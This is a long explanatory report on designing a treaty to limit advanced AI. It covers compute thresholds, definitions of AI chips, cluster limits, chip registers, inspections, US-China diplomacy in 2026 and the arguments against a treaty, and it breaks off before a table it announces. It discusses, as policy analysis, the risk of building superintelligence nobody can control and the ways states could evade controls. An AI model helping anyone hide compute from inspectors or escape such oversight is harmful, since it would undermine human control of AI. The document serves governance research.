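# Design questions for a treaty on advanced AI: which chips to track, who may train, where to set the limits, and what happens to existing models

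## What a treaty on advanced AI would limit, and where negotiations stand

A treaty on advanced AI would commit states to limiting how capable AI systems become, or how quickly. No such treaty exists. Since 2025 several groups have published drafts or outlines of one, and they disagree about how much to forbid. Some would stop development for decades, while others would slow it, inspect it, or set limits that no model may exceed. Most of the proposals are motivated by the worry that a developer will build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. The drafters expect ASI to develop from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

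Some specialists share that worry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They add that a government might want limits for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, AI-assisted weapons and the fear that a rival's AI will undermine nuclear deterrence.

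### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a list of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values. In the first and largest training run, the developer passes text through the model in small pieces, called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. Software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold much of what the text contained, though nobody can read it directly from them. In post-training, the developer trains the model further with other data and other measures of success, until it follows instructions, works through long problems and operates software. Running the finished model with its weights fixed is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it.

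Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Inference needs only the first two. So training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand-token reply from that model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training it takes as much arithmetic as about thirty billion such replies.

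AI hardware is usually measured against NVIDIA's H100, a chip that performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at Stargate, a data centre in Texas. If each chip matched an H100 and spent 40% of its capacity on useful arithmetic, 100,000 of them would perform roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five months. Newer chips are faster, so the true figure may well be higher.

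Training and inference also use hardware differently. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that in training, every chip has to share its results with every other before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips must work as one machine. Inference is easier to split into separate jobs for separate users. A treaty can make use of this difference, and it can restrict more than one stage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says authorities might need separate capacities to restrict training, post-training and inference. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a ban on large training runs comes too late for that model, and authorities can only control who runs it.

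### Why drafters start from the chips

Chips are easier for inspectors to track than code or weights. They are bulky and expensive, and frontier training needs thousands of them in one place, with enough power to run them. Code and weights are files that can be carried on a pocket drive or sent abroad over a network, and inspectors can't count the copies.

AI chips also come from very few companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, says in the *Summary* of its draft that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues write in Mint that ASML's mirrors come from a single German supplier, and that moving one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Chips that have already left the factory should also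 appear in tax records, because a company that spends millions on computers will want the deduction.

The United States already restricts China's access to AI chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* describes the restrictions of late 2026, after which the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, told analysts that training of its models would slow. The controls do have an effect, but the same article reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that under the older controls rented access to chips abroad supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing capacity and smuggled chips a further fifth. A treaty would have an advantage over export controls because the state holding the chips would have agreed to let inspectors in, but existing chips that nobody has declared would remain a problem.

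Controlling hardware is also an incomplete solution because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, which a cap on FLOP does not prevent. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some research as well as training. The Berkeley group, whose plan relies more heavily on chips, concedes that cheating becomes easier to hide as training algorithms grow more efficient.

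### Five proposals and what each is for

The MIRI draft, which the institute's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, is the strictest and most complete, with fifteen articles and a commentary on precedents. States would stop advancing general AI capability until someone can build artificial superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. People could keep using existing models. The halt is meant to start before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead, sitting together on an executive council, and other countries would join them. The team says the political will does not yet exist.

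*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan aims to delay superintelligence, which in the scenario would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had done nothing. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when frontier systems reach the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training continues only in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

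Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty* in 2025. It would ban nothing at the outset, but a developer using more than a certain amount of training computation would have to submit its models, security and management to outside audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk looked unacceptable. How much the treaty limits development would therefore depend on what the auditors find and whether governments let them act on it.

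More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper released in early October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which could run approved models but would be useless in practice for training new ones. Older chips would go out of service as the new ones arrived. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more. They would allow internationally governed sites, which they call scientific preserves, where training-capable chips could still run declared research.

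The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026) focuses on how models behave. Governments would agree on red lines for frontier AI and set up a body to oversee them. This leaves open how to regulate hardware, and it depends almost entirely on defining the red lines clearly enough to test whether a model has crossed one.

### How the aim changes the limits

A halt needs low limits. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP because nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear, and setting the limit too high could be an irreversible mistake. They also argue that a fixed amount of computation produces a more capable model every year, so a limit that seems harsh when the treaty is signed will seem milder later. Their limit is only slightly below the computation used to train many near-frontier models of 2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a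 Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the assumptions used above for Astra, the Stargate chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

*AI breakout time* argues that pausing development at a high level of capability leaves everyone else less time to react if a state openly abandons the treaty. Breakout time is how long that state would need to reach the forbidden capability. Existing models already help researchers build their successors, and better models help more, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it. This assumes that AI assistance speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder, which is plausible but unsettled. If the assumption holds, the argument counts against pausing at the level of top human experts, where Plan A would stop.

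A slowdown, by contrast, needs limits that rise while development continues, hold during the pause, and rise again afterwards, so somebody must have the authority to change them and a reason the other side accepts. Holding a limit fixed is also difficult. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if both countries obey a pause but keep building data centres, a secret project needs less time each year to reach the frozen frontier, even though the capability gap between the two countries has not changed.

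Suppose, as an illustration, that a state can secretly divert 5% of a stock equivalent to five million H100s, or 250,000 of them, and that the forbidden step takes 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the job would take about 116 days. If the stock doubles every year without breaking any rule on its size, and inspectors still miss 5% of it, then after three years the same job would take about two weeks, leaving inspectors much less time to notice it. A slowdown must therefore either cap the growth of computing capacity or improve its inspections at the same pace.

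The hardwired pause avoids part of this, because the added chips could not usefully train models. States would instead have to find, register and retire the older chips. Oversight above a threshold also needs a number, but the number only determines who gets audited. Auditors would be overwhelmed with harmless cases if it were too low and could miss dangerous models if it were too high.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

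Governments are negotiating about AI, but not about any of these limits. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) valued the talks mainly for what they could reveal about Beijing's progress and weaknesses. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Later that month, when President Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

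The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's title doesn't imply that it will cover ASI in the drafters' sense. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November. They are to prevent misunderstandings, exchange good practice in testing models before release, and set up a direct channel through which each side can alert the other to serious incidents. The dialogue would continue at the next summit, in Shenzhen.

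Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence, but not its definition. The only specific item came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that both presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would check compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military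 Situations* (2026) repeats an account from China's state news agency in which Xi spoke more broadly of keeping AI under human control.

Neither an incident channel nor an understanding about weapons limits what a state may train, though both are worth having and a treaty could grow out of them. The MIRI draft's own path to adoption starts with modest joint commitments and secure lines between officials. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

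Washington's position on anything wider is firmer. At the United Nations it has rejected centralised international control of AI, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The administration has chosen a voluntary accord for its own companies, which Trump and the heads of six technology firms signed at the White House in September. A treaty would have to bind those firms by law, but the accord is a promise of self-policing, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

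Other states are joining American and Chinese initiatives. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure AI supply chains, and 37 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July. The two groups are not yet opposing alliances, since they overlap a little (Kazakhstan belongs to both) and Pax Silica is not binding. The MIRI draft assumes that most countries would follow if the United States and China agreed, and perhaps they would.

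### The case against any treaty

Many opponents of a treaty accept that advanced AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for the industry to "pace the frontier", but in a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

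The American government puts the first of those reasons more bluntly. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump told reporters after Shenzhen, "But whoever wins SI wins." He was open to moderate rules, but not to any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent makes the case on defensive grounds, arguing that Chinese models are already used in cyberattacks and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, a treaty that froze the frontier would hold back defences as well as threats, and attackers who ignored it would gain. The argument is weakest if the frontier model is itself the danger, because being the first to build a system that nobody can control would not protect anyone.

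TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American companies' appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". A country some months behind would understandably suspect that a leader proposing a joint slowdown wants to keep its lead. Americans who oppose a pause fear that China would use it to catch up. Either fear is enough to prevent an agreement, even though both could not come true under the same one.

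Another problem is that countries may cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause as a game in which both countries are better off pausing, because the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development fall while neither loses its share of strategic control. But each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Between equals, the agreement survives only if a cheater would need a lead of at least a certain length to settle the contest. These results depend on assumed payoffs, which governments dispute. The Berkeley group responds that the United States and China would be playing a repeated game, in which a state that cheats loses the agreement's benefits in every later year, and that a violation on the scale of Astra's training would be very hard to pass off as ordinary business. The second point is stronger, because a state that expected its breakout to be decisive would have little reason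 to care about later years.

A more recent objection is that a treaty may be unnecessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the American frontier. It estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models, reuse proven methods and obtain American secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States could regulate its own companies and keep much of its lead without a treaty. One such domestic plan, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would have auditors verify how each company divides its computing capacity and would cap the share used to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by about a year.

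They also think a year is most likely too little, and would spend it negotiating a longer arrangement, either Plan A or the MIRI draft. Lifland, their colleague at the AI Futures Project, gives Amodei the same answer, arguing that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and that no American lead is that long. The disagreement depends on how long it will take to learn to build these systems safely, which nobody has measured. ChinaTalk's argument removes much of the need for a treaty if it takes a year or two, but if it takes a decade, a slowdown by one country would end well before the research is done.

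Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful capabilities and America's technological lead, expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors, cost industry and investors money, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the race worse, but a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe far below their 10% could reasonably reject the agreement. Political support could shift either way. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

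## Deciding which chips and clusters count

A government that joined a treaty like the MIRI draft would first need to know which of its computers the rules covered. The drafters have to decide which types of chip fall under the treaty and how many of them an owner may keep together before having to declare them and admit inspectors. Each decision affects the other. A limit of a few dozen chips would matter to almost nobody if it applied only to the processors in AI data centres, but it could cover an office full of laptops if it applied to every chip that can run a neural network.

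### Four ways to define an AI chip

Drafters could define AI chips as chips designed for AI. Most of today's products are easy to sort this way, but a chip's purpose is hard to prove, and a manufacturer could try to avoid controls by selling its next AI chip as a graphics card. A chip's use can also change, as when researchers found that the arithmetic graphics processors do for games also trains neural networks. The definition would therefore need another clause for chips that people can repurpose, and that clause may cover more chips than the original definition.

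Performance is easier to check because manufacturers publish how much arithmetic their chips can do per second, and inspectors can confirm the figure with a test program. But if the limit applies to each chip, manufacturers can design products that fall just below it, and buyers can use enough slow chips to do the work of a fast one. A limit on the combined speed of a group of chips is harder to get around.

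Memory and interconnect (the links that carry data between chips) also affect what a chip can do, because a training run has to store the model and share results between chips. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their circuits for multiplying matrices and their large stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Relabelling a chip would not hide either feature. But some AI chips, such as those from Groq and Cerebras, keep their data on the processor itself instead. Link speed is also easy to reduce. When the United States based its 2022 export limits partly on link speed, NVIDIA made a version of its chip for China with slower links and the same arithmetic speed, and the 2023 rules dropped the link-speed test.

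The last option is to decide which chips count by their manufacturing process. Manufacturers know which process made each chip, and few factories can run the newest processes. However, a chip's process doesn't show what the chip does, since the processes that make AI chips also make phone chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They rely mainly on a cluster's combined speed, add a limit on its memory, and use the manufacturing process mostly to decide which exports to restrict. These are sensible uses of each measure, but their text still defines a covered cluster as a set of AI chips, so a chip's purpose still matters.

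### Total Processing Performance

Chips do arithmetic on numbers of different sizes. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but most AI chips can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so a chip's speed means little unless its maker also gives the precision. Total Processing Performance, or TPP, combines the two:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip performs per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. The bit length is how many bits each of the multiplied numbers has. The treaty texts also specify "non-sparse" speeds, which excludes the higher figures manufacturers quote for models where the chip can skip many zeros.

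An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it performs 990 trillion, which gives the same TPP (2 × 990 × 8). Governments are already familiar with the measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists it as an alternative to counting FLOP per second and cites a guide to American export controls for it.

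Some chips, unlike the H100, have a different TPP at different precisions. Suppose a company designs an inference chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits but 1,200 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is 9,600 at 16 bits and 19,200 at 8 bits. Twenty-six of these chips would equal 15.8 H100s by the first figure and 31.5 by the second, so the choice of precision would determine whether they exceeded a limit of 16. The MIRI draft and its sister text give the formula but don't state which precision to use when the results differ. Using the highest figure would be safer, since an owner who wanted to train a model would use whichever precision worked fastest.

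### What the book version covers

That sister text appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Article II defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". The definition lists graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs), and it may also cover hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. A bracketed note leaves the precise definition to an unwritten annex.

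If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* leaves other gaps for its annexes to fill. Article II lists only some chip-making equipment, and the annexes would also have to define which factories and related hardware would be monitored and which stages of production inspectors would follow. The missing definition of an AI chip matters most, because the rules on clusters, factories and exports all use the term.

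A wider category, "advanced computer chips", includes everything made on a 28-nanometre process or newer. "28-nanometre" is an industry label for a generation of manufacturing that reached the market around 2011. Most AI chips now come from TSMC's five-nanometre generation, according to Scher and colleagues. The 28-nanometre limit is several generations older, so it also covers many phone and car chips. Parties could trade those freely with each other but would need authorisation to sell them to a non-party. Because the text treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips, an AI chip made on an older process would fall outside the treaty. Such a chip would be slow and use a lot of power, so the gap is probably small.

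A covered cluster is a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, which is 15,840 trillion FLOP per second or a TPP of 253,440. Chips in different machines count together in any of these cases:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between the machines is above 25 gigabits per second.
- Their owner has networked them to work on the same job.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower. Examples of covered clusters include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a single cabinet holding 72 newer chips.

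The definition covers clusters of more than 16 H100s, so two eight-chip servers, which contain exactly 16, fall outside it. But Article V describes the exempt groups as having fewer than 16. Lawyers would have to fix this inconsistency, because two standard servers are what a small company or a university department might buy.

Owners could keep smaller groups of chips anywhere, without inspection. They could not combine these chips into a covered cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. A state also could not split up a covered cluster to bring the pieces under the limit. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to detect anyone assembling a new cluster from separate purchases. Scher and colleagues take this to mean monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but they would not require everyone to register every chip.

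### What 16 chips can do

At 16-bit precision, 16 H100s have a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Training never reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 50% utilisation, the cluster delivers about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, it would reach a training limit of, for example, 10²² FLOP in about 1.26 million seconds, or 15 days.

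| Training computation | What it marks | Time at 16-bit precision | Time at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting and approval begin in the MIRI draft | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any training run | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Rough size of the largest recent runs | 2,000 years | 1,000 years |

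The 8-bit times are half as long because the H100 runs twice as fast at that precision and the treaty counts every operation in full. It counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. Scher and colleagues use the 8-bit times in their commentary and call the assumptions "realistic but optimistic".

An owner could therefore pass the reporting threshold in a week or two on chips that nobody has to declare. The duty to report would still apply, but inspectors would have no declared cluster to visit. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they think training at this scale has been harmless so far. They also point out that the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP would be impractical to reach on such a small cluster.

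This is a fair answer for new models, since few people would wait two to four years for one that was already out of date, but it is weaker for existing models. The limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop people from substantially modifying models whose weights anyone can download, and an undeclared cluster could reach it in ten weeks. For small owners, enforcing the ban on such modifications would therefore depend more on penalties and informants than on inspections.

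Lowering the cluster limit would not solve the problem. The limit would have to be about a third of one H100 for an untracked cluster to need a full year to reach 10²² FLOP at 8-bit precision, and that would put single desktop computers under inspection. The drafters could instead raise the reporting line to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, what 16 chips can do in a year. The reporting line would then match the cluster limit, but the authorities would no longer see the smaller runs that might give warning of better training methods.

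### Whether 16 is too low or too high

One reader of the MIRI draft objected online that a limit of 16 chips seemed a bit too low. The reader argued that the largest training runs to date have not caused a catastrophe, so it should be enough to stop small clusters from repeating them, and a cluster that would need 2,000 years to do so is smaller than necessary. The reader considered a delay of 50 years sufficient, which would allow about 64 chips even if algorithms became ten times as efficient as today's.

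The arithmetic is correct. At 50% utilisation, 64 H100s deliver 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and would need 50 years to reach a tenth of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the same chips could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or in six months at 8-bit precision. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much training is dangerous, which determines the cluster limit. The tenfold allowance is also too small. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the allowance would run out in about two years. To make it last 50 years, the treaty would have to hold such progress to about 5% a year.

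Another reader added that 16 chips do not have enough memory for frontier training. Together they hold 1,280 gigabytes, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its correction and some running averages. That is enough for about 80 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. But memory is a weaker barrier than it looks, because engineers can use slower methods that need less of it, and a small model trained on more text can match an older, larger one.

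Other drafts allow much larger clusters. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, begins regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) begins at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. Both would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Running at half its peak speed, a cluster just under each proposal's hardware limit would reach that proposal's training ban in more than 600 years under *A Narrow Path*, about 63 years under *Keep the Future Human*, and four years under the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft has the strictest hardware limit of the three, yet an unregulated cluster could reach its training ban soonest.

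Better algorithms would shrink that room further. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, about five chips could do the work of 16 after one year, and a single chip could do it within three years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges in a footnote that 16 is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues think the limit might have to come down to eight. Under both texts, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days in an emergency. But if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress.

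Enforcement also limits how low the threshold can be. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They chose 16 partly because enforcing a lower threshold looked increasingly infeasible. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the threshold by accident.

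The choice between a limit of eight chips and one of 64 therefore matters less than whether the treaty's restrictions on research work. The two numbers differ by a factor of eight, which is less than two years of progress at the historical rate. Any limit in that range could last for a long time if the restrictions work, but even the lowest would not last if they fail.

### Gaming cards, laptops and other hard cases

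The dispute over consumer hardware began when the book's online supplement described AI chips like the H100 as tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than the processors in ordinary computers. Critics replied that the right comparison was with gaming graphics cards, because their owners would run into the restrictions first and the cards are much closer to AI chips in speed. The H100 and NVIDIA's RTX 5080 gaming card both perform somewhat more than 50 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But the H100 is several times faster on the lower-precision matrix arithmetic that AI training uses, and it has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 on the gaming card.

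Someone who had helped write the supplement answered that both comparisons matter, because the world could accept restrictions on the best gaming cards but not on laptops. That is a reasonable test, and a 16-chip limit does well on it for individuals. If a gaming card has a quarter of an H100's TPP, its owner would need more than 64 of them in one place to be covered. No household has that many. A large gaming café might, and on a literal reading it would have to register, because the treaty counts chips in the same place as one cluster even if they aren't connected.

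Desktop AI machines are closer to the limit. NVIDIA sells desktop cards for AI work, and many have at least a third of the performance of its data-centre chips, so 49 could be enough to exceed the limit. The person who defended the comparison expected the treaty to control them, but also said the drafters had largely left the question to the future technical body. The MIRI draft's memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the amount that 16 H100s hold, and it could cover some desktop machines in much smaller numbers. Certain models share 128 gigabytes or more between the main processor and the accelerator. If all of that counts as accelerator memory, 11 of them would form a covered cluster, even though their combined speed is far below the limit. The annex should specify whether shared memory counts, and it could reasonably require a cluster to have some minimum speed as well.

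If a treaty lists types of chip without setting a minimum performance, it could cover ordinary office laptops. Many new laptops contain an NPU, and the definition of AI chips explicitly includes NPUs. An NPU that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320, about 2% of an H100's. A company with 800 such laptops in one building would have slightly more than 16 H100-equivalents and, on paper, a covered cluster. The bandwidth test wouldn't exclude them, because it adds up the connections between machines, and 26 office computers with one-gigabit connections together exceed 25 gigabits per second.

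The treaty could avoid office inspections of this kind by setting a minimum performance for each chip. If it ignored every chip with less than a tenth of an H100's TPP, laptops like these would be exempt, while gaming cards and desktop AI cards would still count. Someone could in theory build a cluster from exempt chips, but matching 16 H100s would take more than 160 of them, or several hundred if they came from laptops. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors to later research. This narrower scope keeps the number of owners manageable, but they warn that training methods that need less bandwidth would make consumer hardware more useful to a violator.

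Supercomputers are large enough to count, but many of them do no AI work. The book version lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. This is easy to justify for machines built from the same GPUs as AI data centres, because an operator could switch from weather forecasting to training a model by loading different software. The case is less clear for a supercomputer built only from general-purpose processors, which counts only if those processors qualify as hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring if an operator could set up the chips to train or run AI and the total exceeds the limit.

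Some of these machines belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which may not want any monitoring. In these cases, Scher and colleagues would accept more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They concede that different treatment could damage the agreement if other states thought it unfair. An outright exemption would be worse, because any state could then hide an AI project by placing it at a military site.

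Chips linked over the internet are the hardest case. The 25-gigabit test would usually miss them because it is designed to exclude ordinary connections, but the treaty also counts chips as one cluster if their owner has networked them to work together, whatever the connection speed. Secretly linking small groups of chips into a covered cluster would therefore break the treaty, though an inspector examining any one group would find a legal number of chips. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that groups below the 16-chip line could together carry out banned training, and recommends limiting their memory as well as their speed.

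Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors might need to monitor even fairly small data centres. They consider tracking chips through the supply chain more reliable than searching for the buildings that house them. Several small groups of chips are difficult to recognise as one cluster from the outside, but a government that knows who bought them can ask why one customer needed so many.

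## Finding the chips that exist and following new ones

A treaty has to bring both existing and new chips under inspection. Millions are already in use, some in places that no inspector knows about, so inspectors would have to search for them. Factories are still making more, and inspectors could count those as they leave the factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten build their July 2026 taxonomy around this division. They hold that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under control. Authorities therefore have to bring new chips into monitored sites, find the chips outside them, and prevent misuse at the monitored sites, which depends on checking what declared chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals under these tasks, then asked which tasks would become impossible if a violation needed fewer chips. They concluded that the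 search for hidden chips would fail first, although the proposals focus more on misuse at known sites.

### Registers and the 120-day deadline

Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days from entry into force to find every covered cluster (more than 16 H100-equivalents) in its territory, list the chips and bring them into declared facilities. Its register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The state would send an updated register to the treaty's technical body at least every 90 days.

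Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues consider this consolidation the only feasible option for now, short of destroying the chips, because the chips lack the security features inspectors would need to monitor them from a distance. They expect those features to take another two to five years to develop.

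States could meet the deadline for the register more easily than the deadline for consolidation. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but they accept that moving chips could take longer because the receiving facilities might have to expand. If two million chips had to move and each needed about one kilowatt, including cooling, the new halls would need two gigawatts of power capacity, which no state is likely to build in four months. A separate, later deadline for consolidation would be more realistic.

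Scher and colleagues also suggest staging the deadlines by size. Monitoring would begin in the first ten days at sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, in the next 30 days at those with more than 10,000, and after that at smaller ones. Inspectors could start with the sites that are easiest to find, but states would have more time to hide the others.

A government has strong powers to find chips within its borders. It can require owners to report them, compare the reports with sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send the police if the numbers don't match. Convincing a rival state that it has used these powers honestly is harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Even an honest state would need a way to show that its military bases held no undeclared chips.

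To find hidden chips, the MIRI draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Employees could report a hidden cluster through a protected channel. In a challenge inspection, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit a site because another state suspects a violation there. But the treaty's executive council must approve these inspections, and the council's proactive decisions need every member's agreement. If that rule covers inspection requests, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Negotiators could avoid this by letting an inspection go ahead unless the whole council objects.

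### What size of data centre investigators can find

Satellites can look for data centres without the host state's permission, and the most useful sign is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. It needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array on such a small building would stand out.

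Smaller sites look much more ordinary. One with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container cooled by a type of air conditioner that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The table shows how long a site of each size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban on training, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rough size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. The times assume H100s working at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

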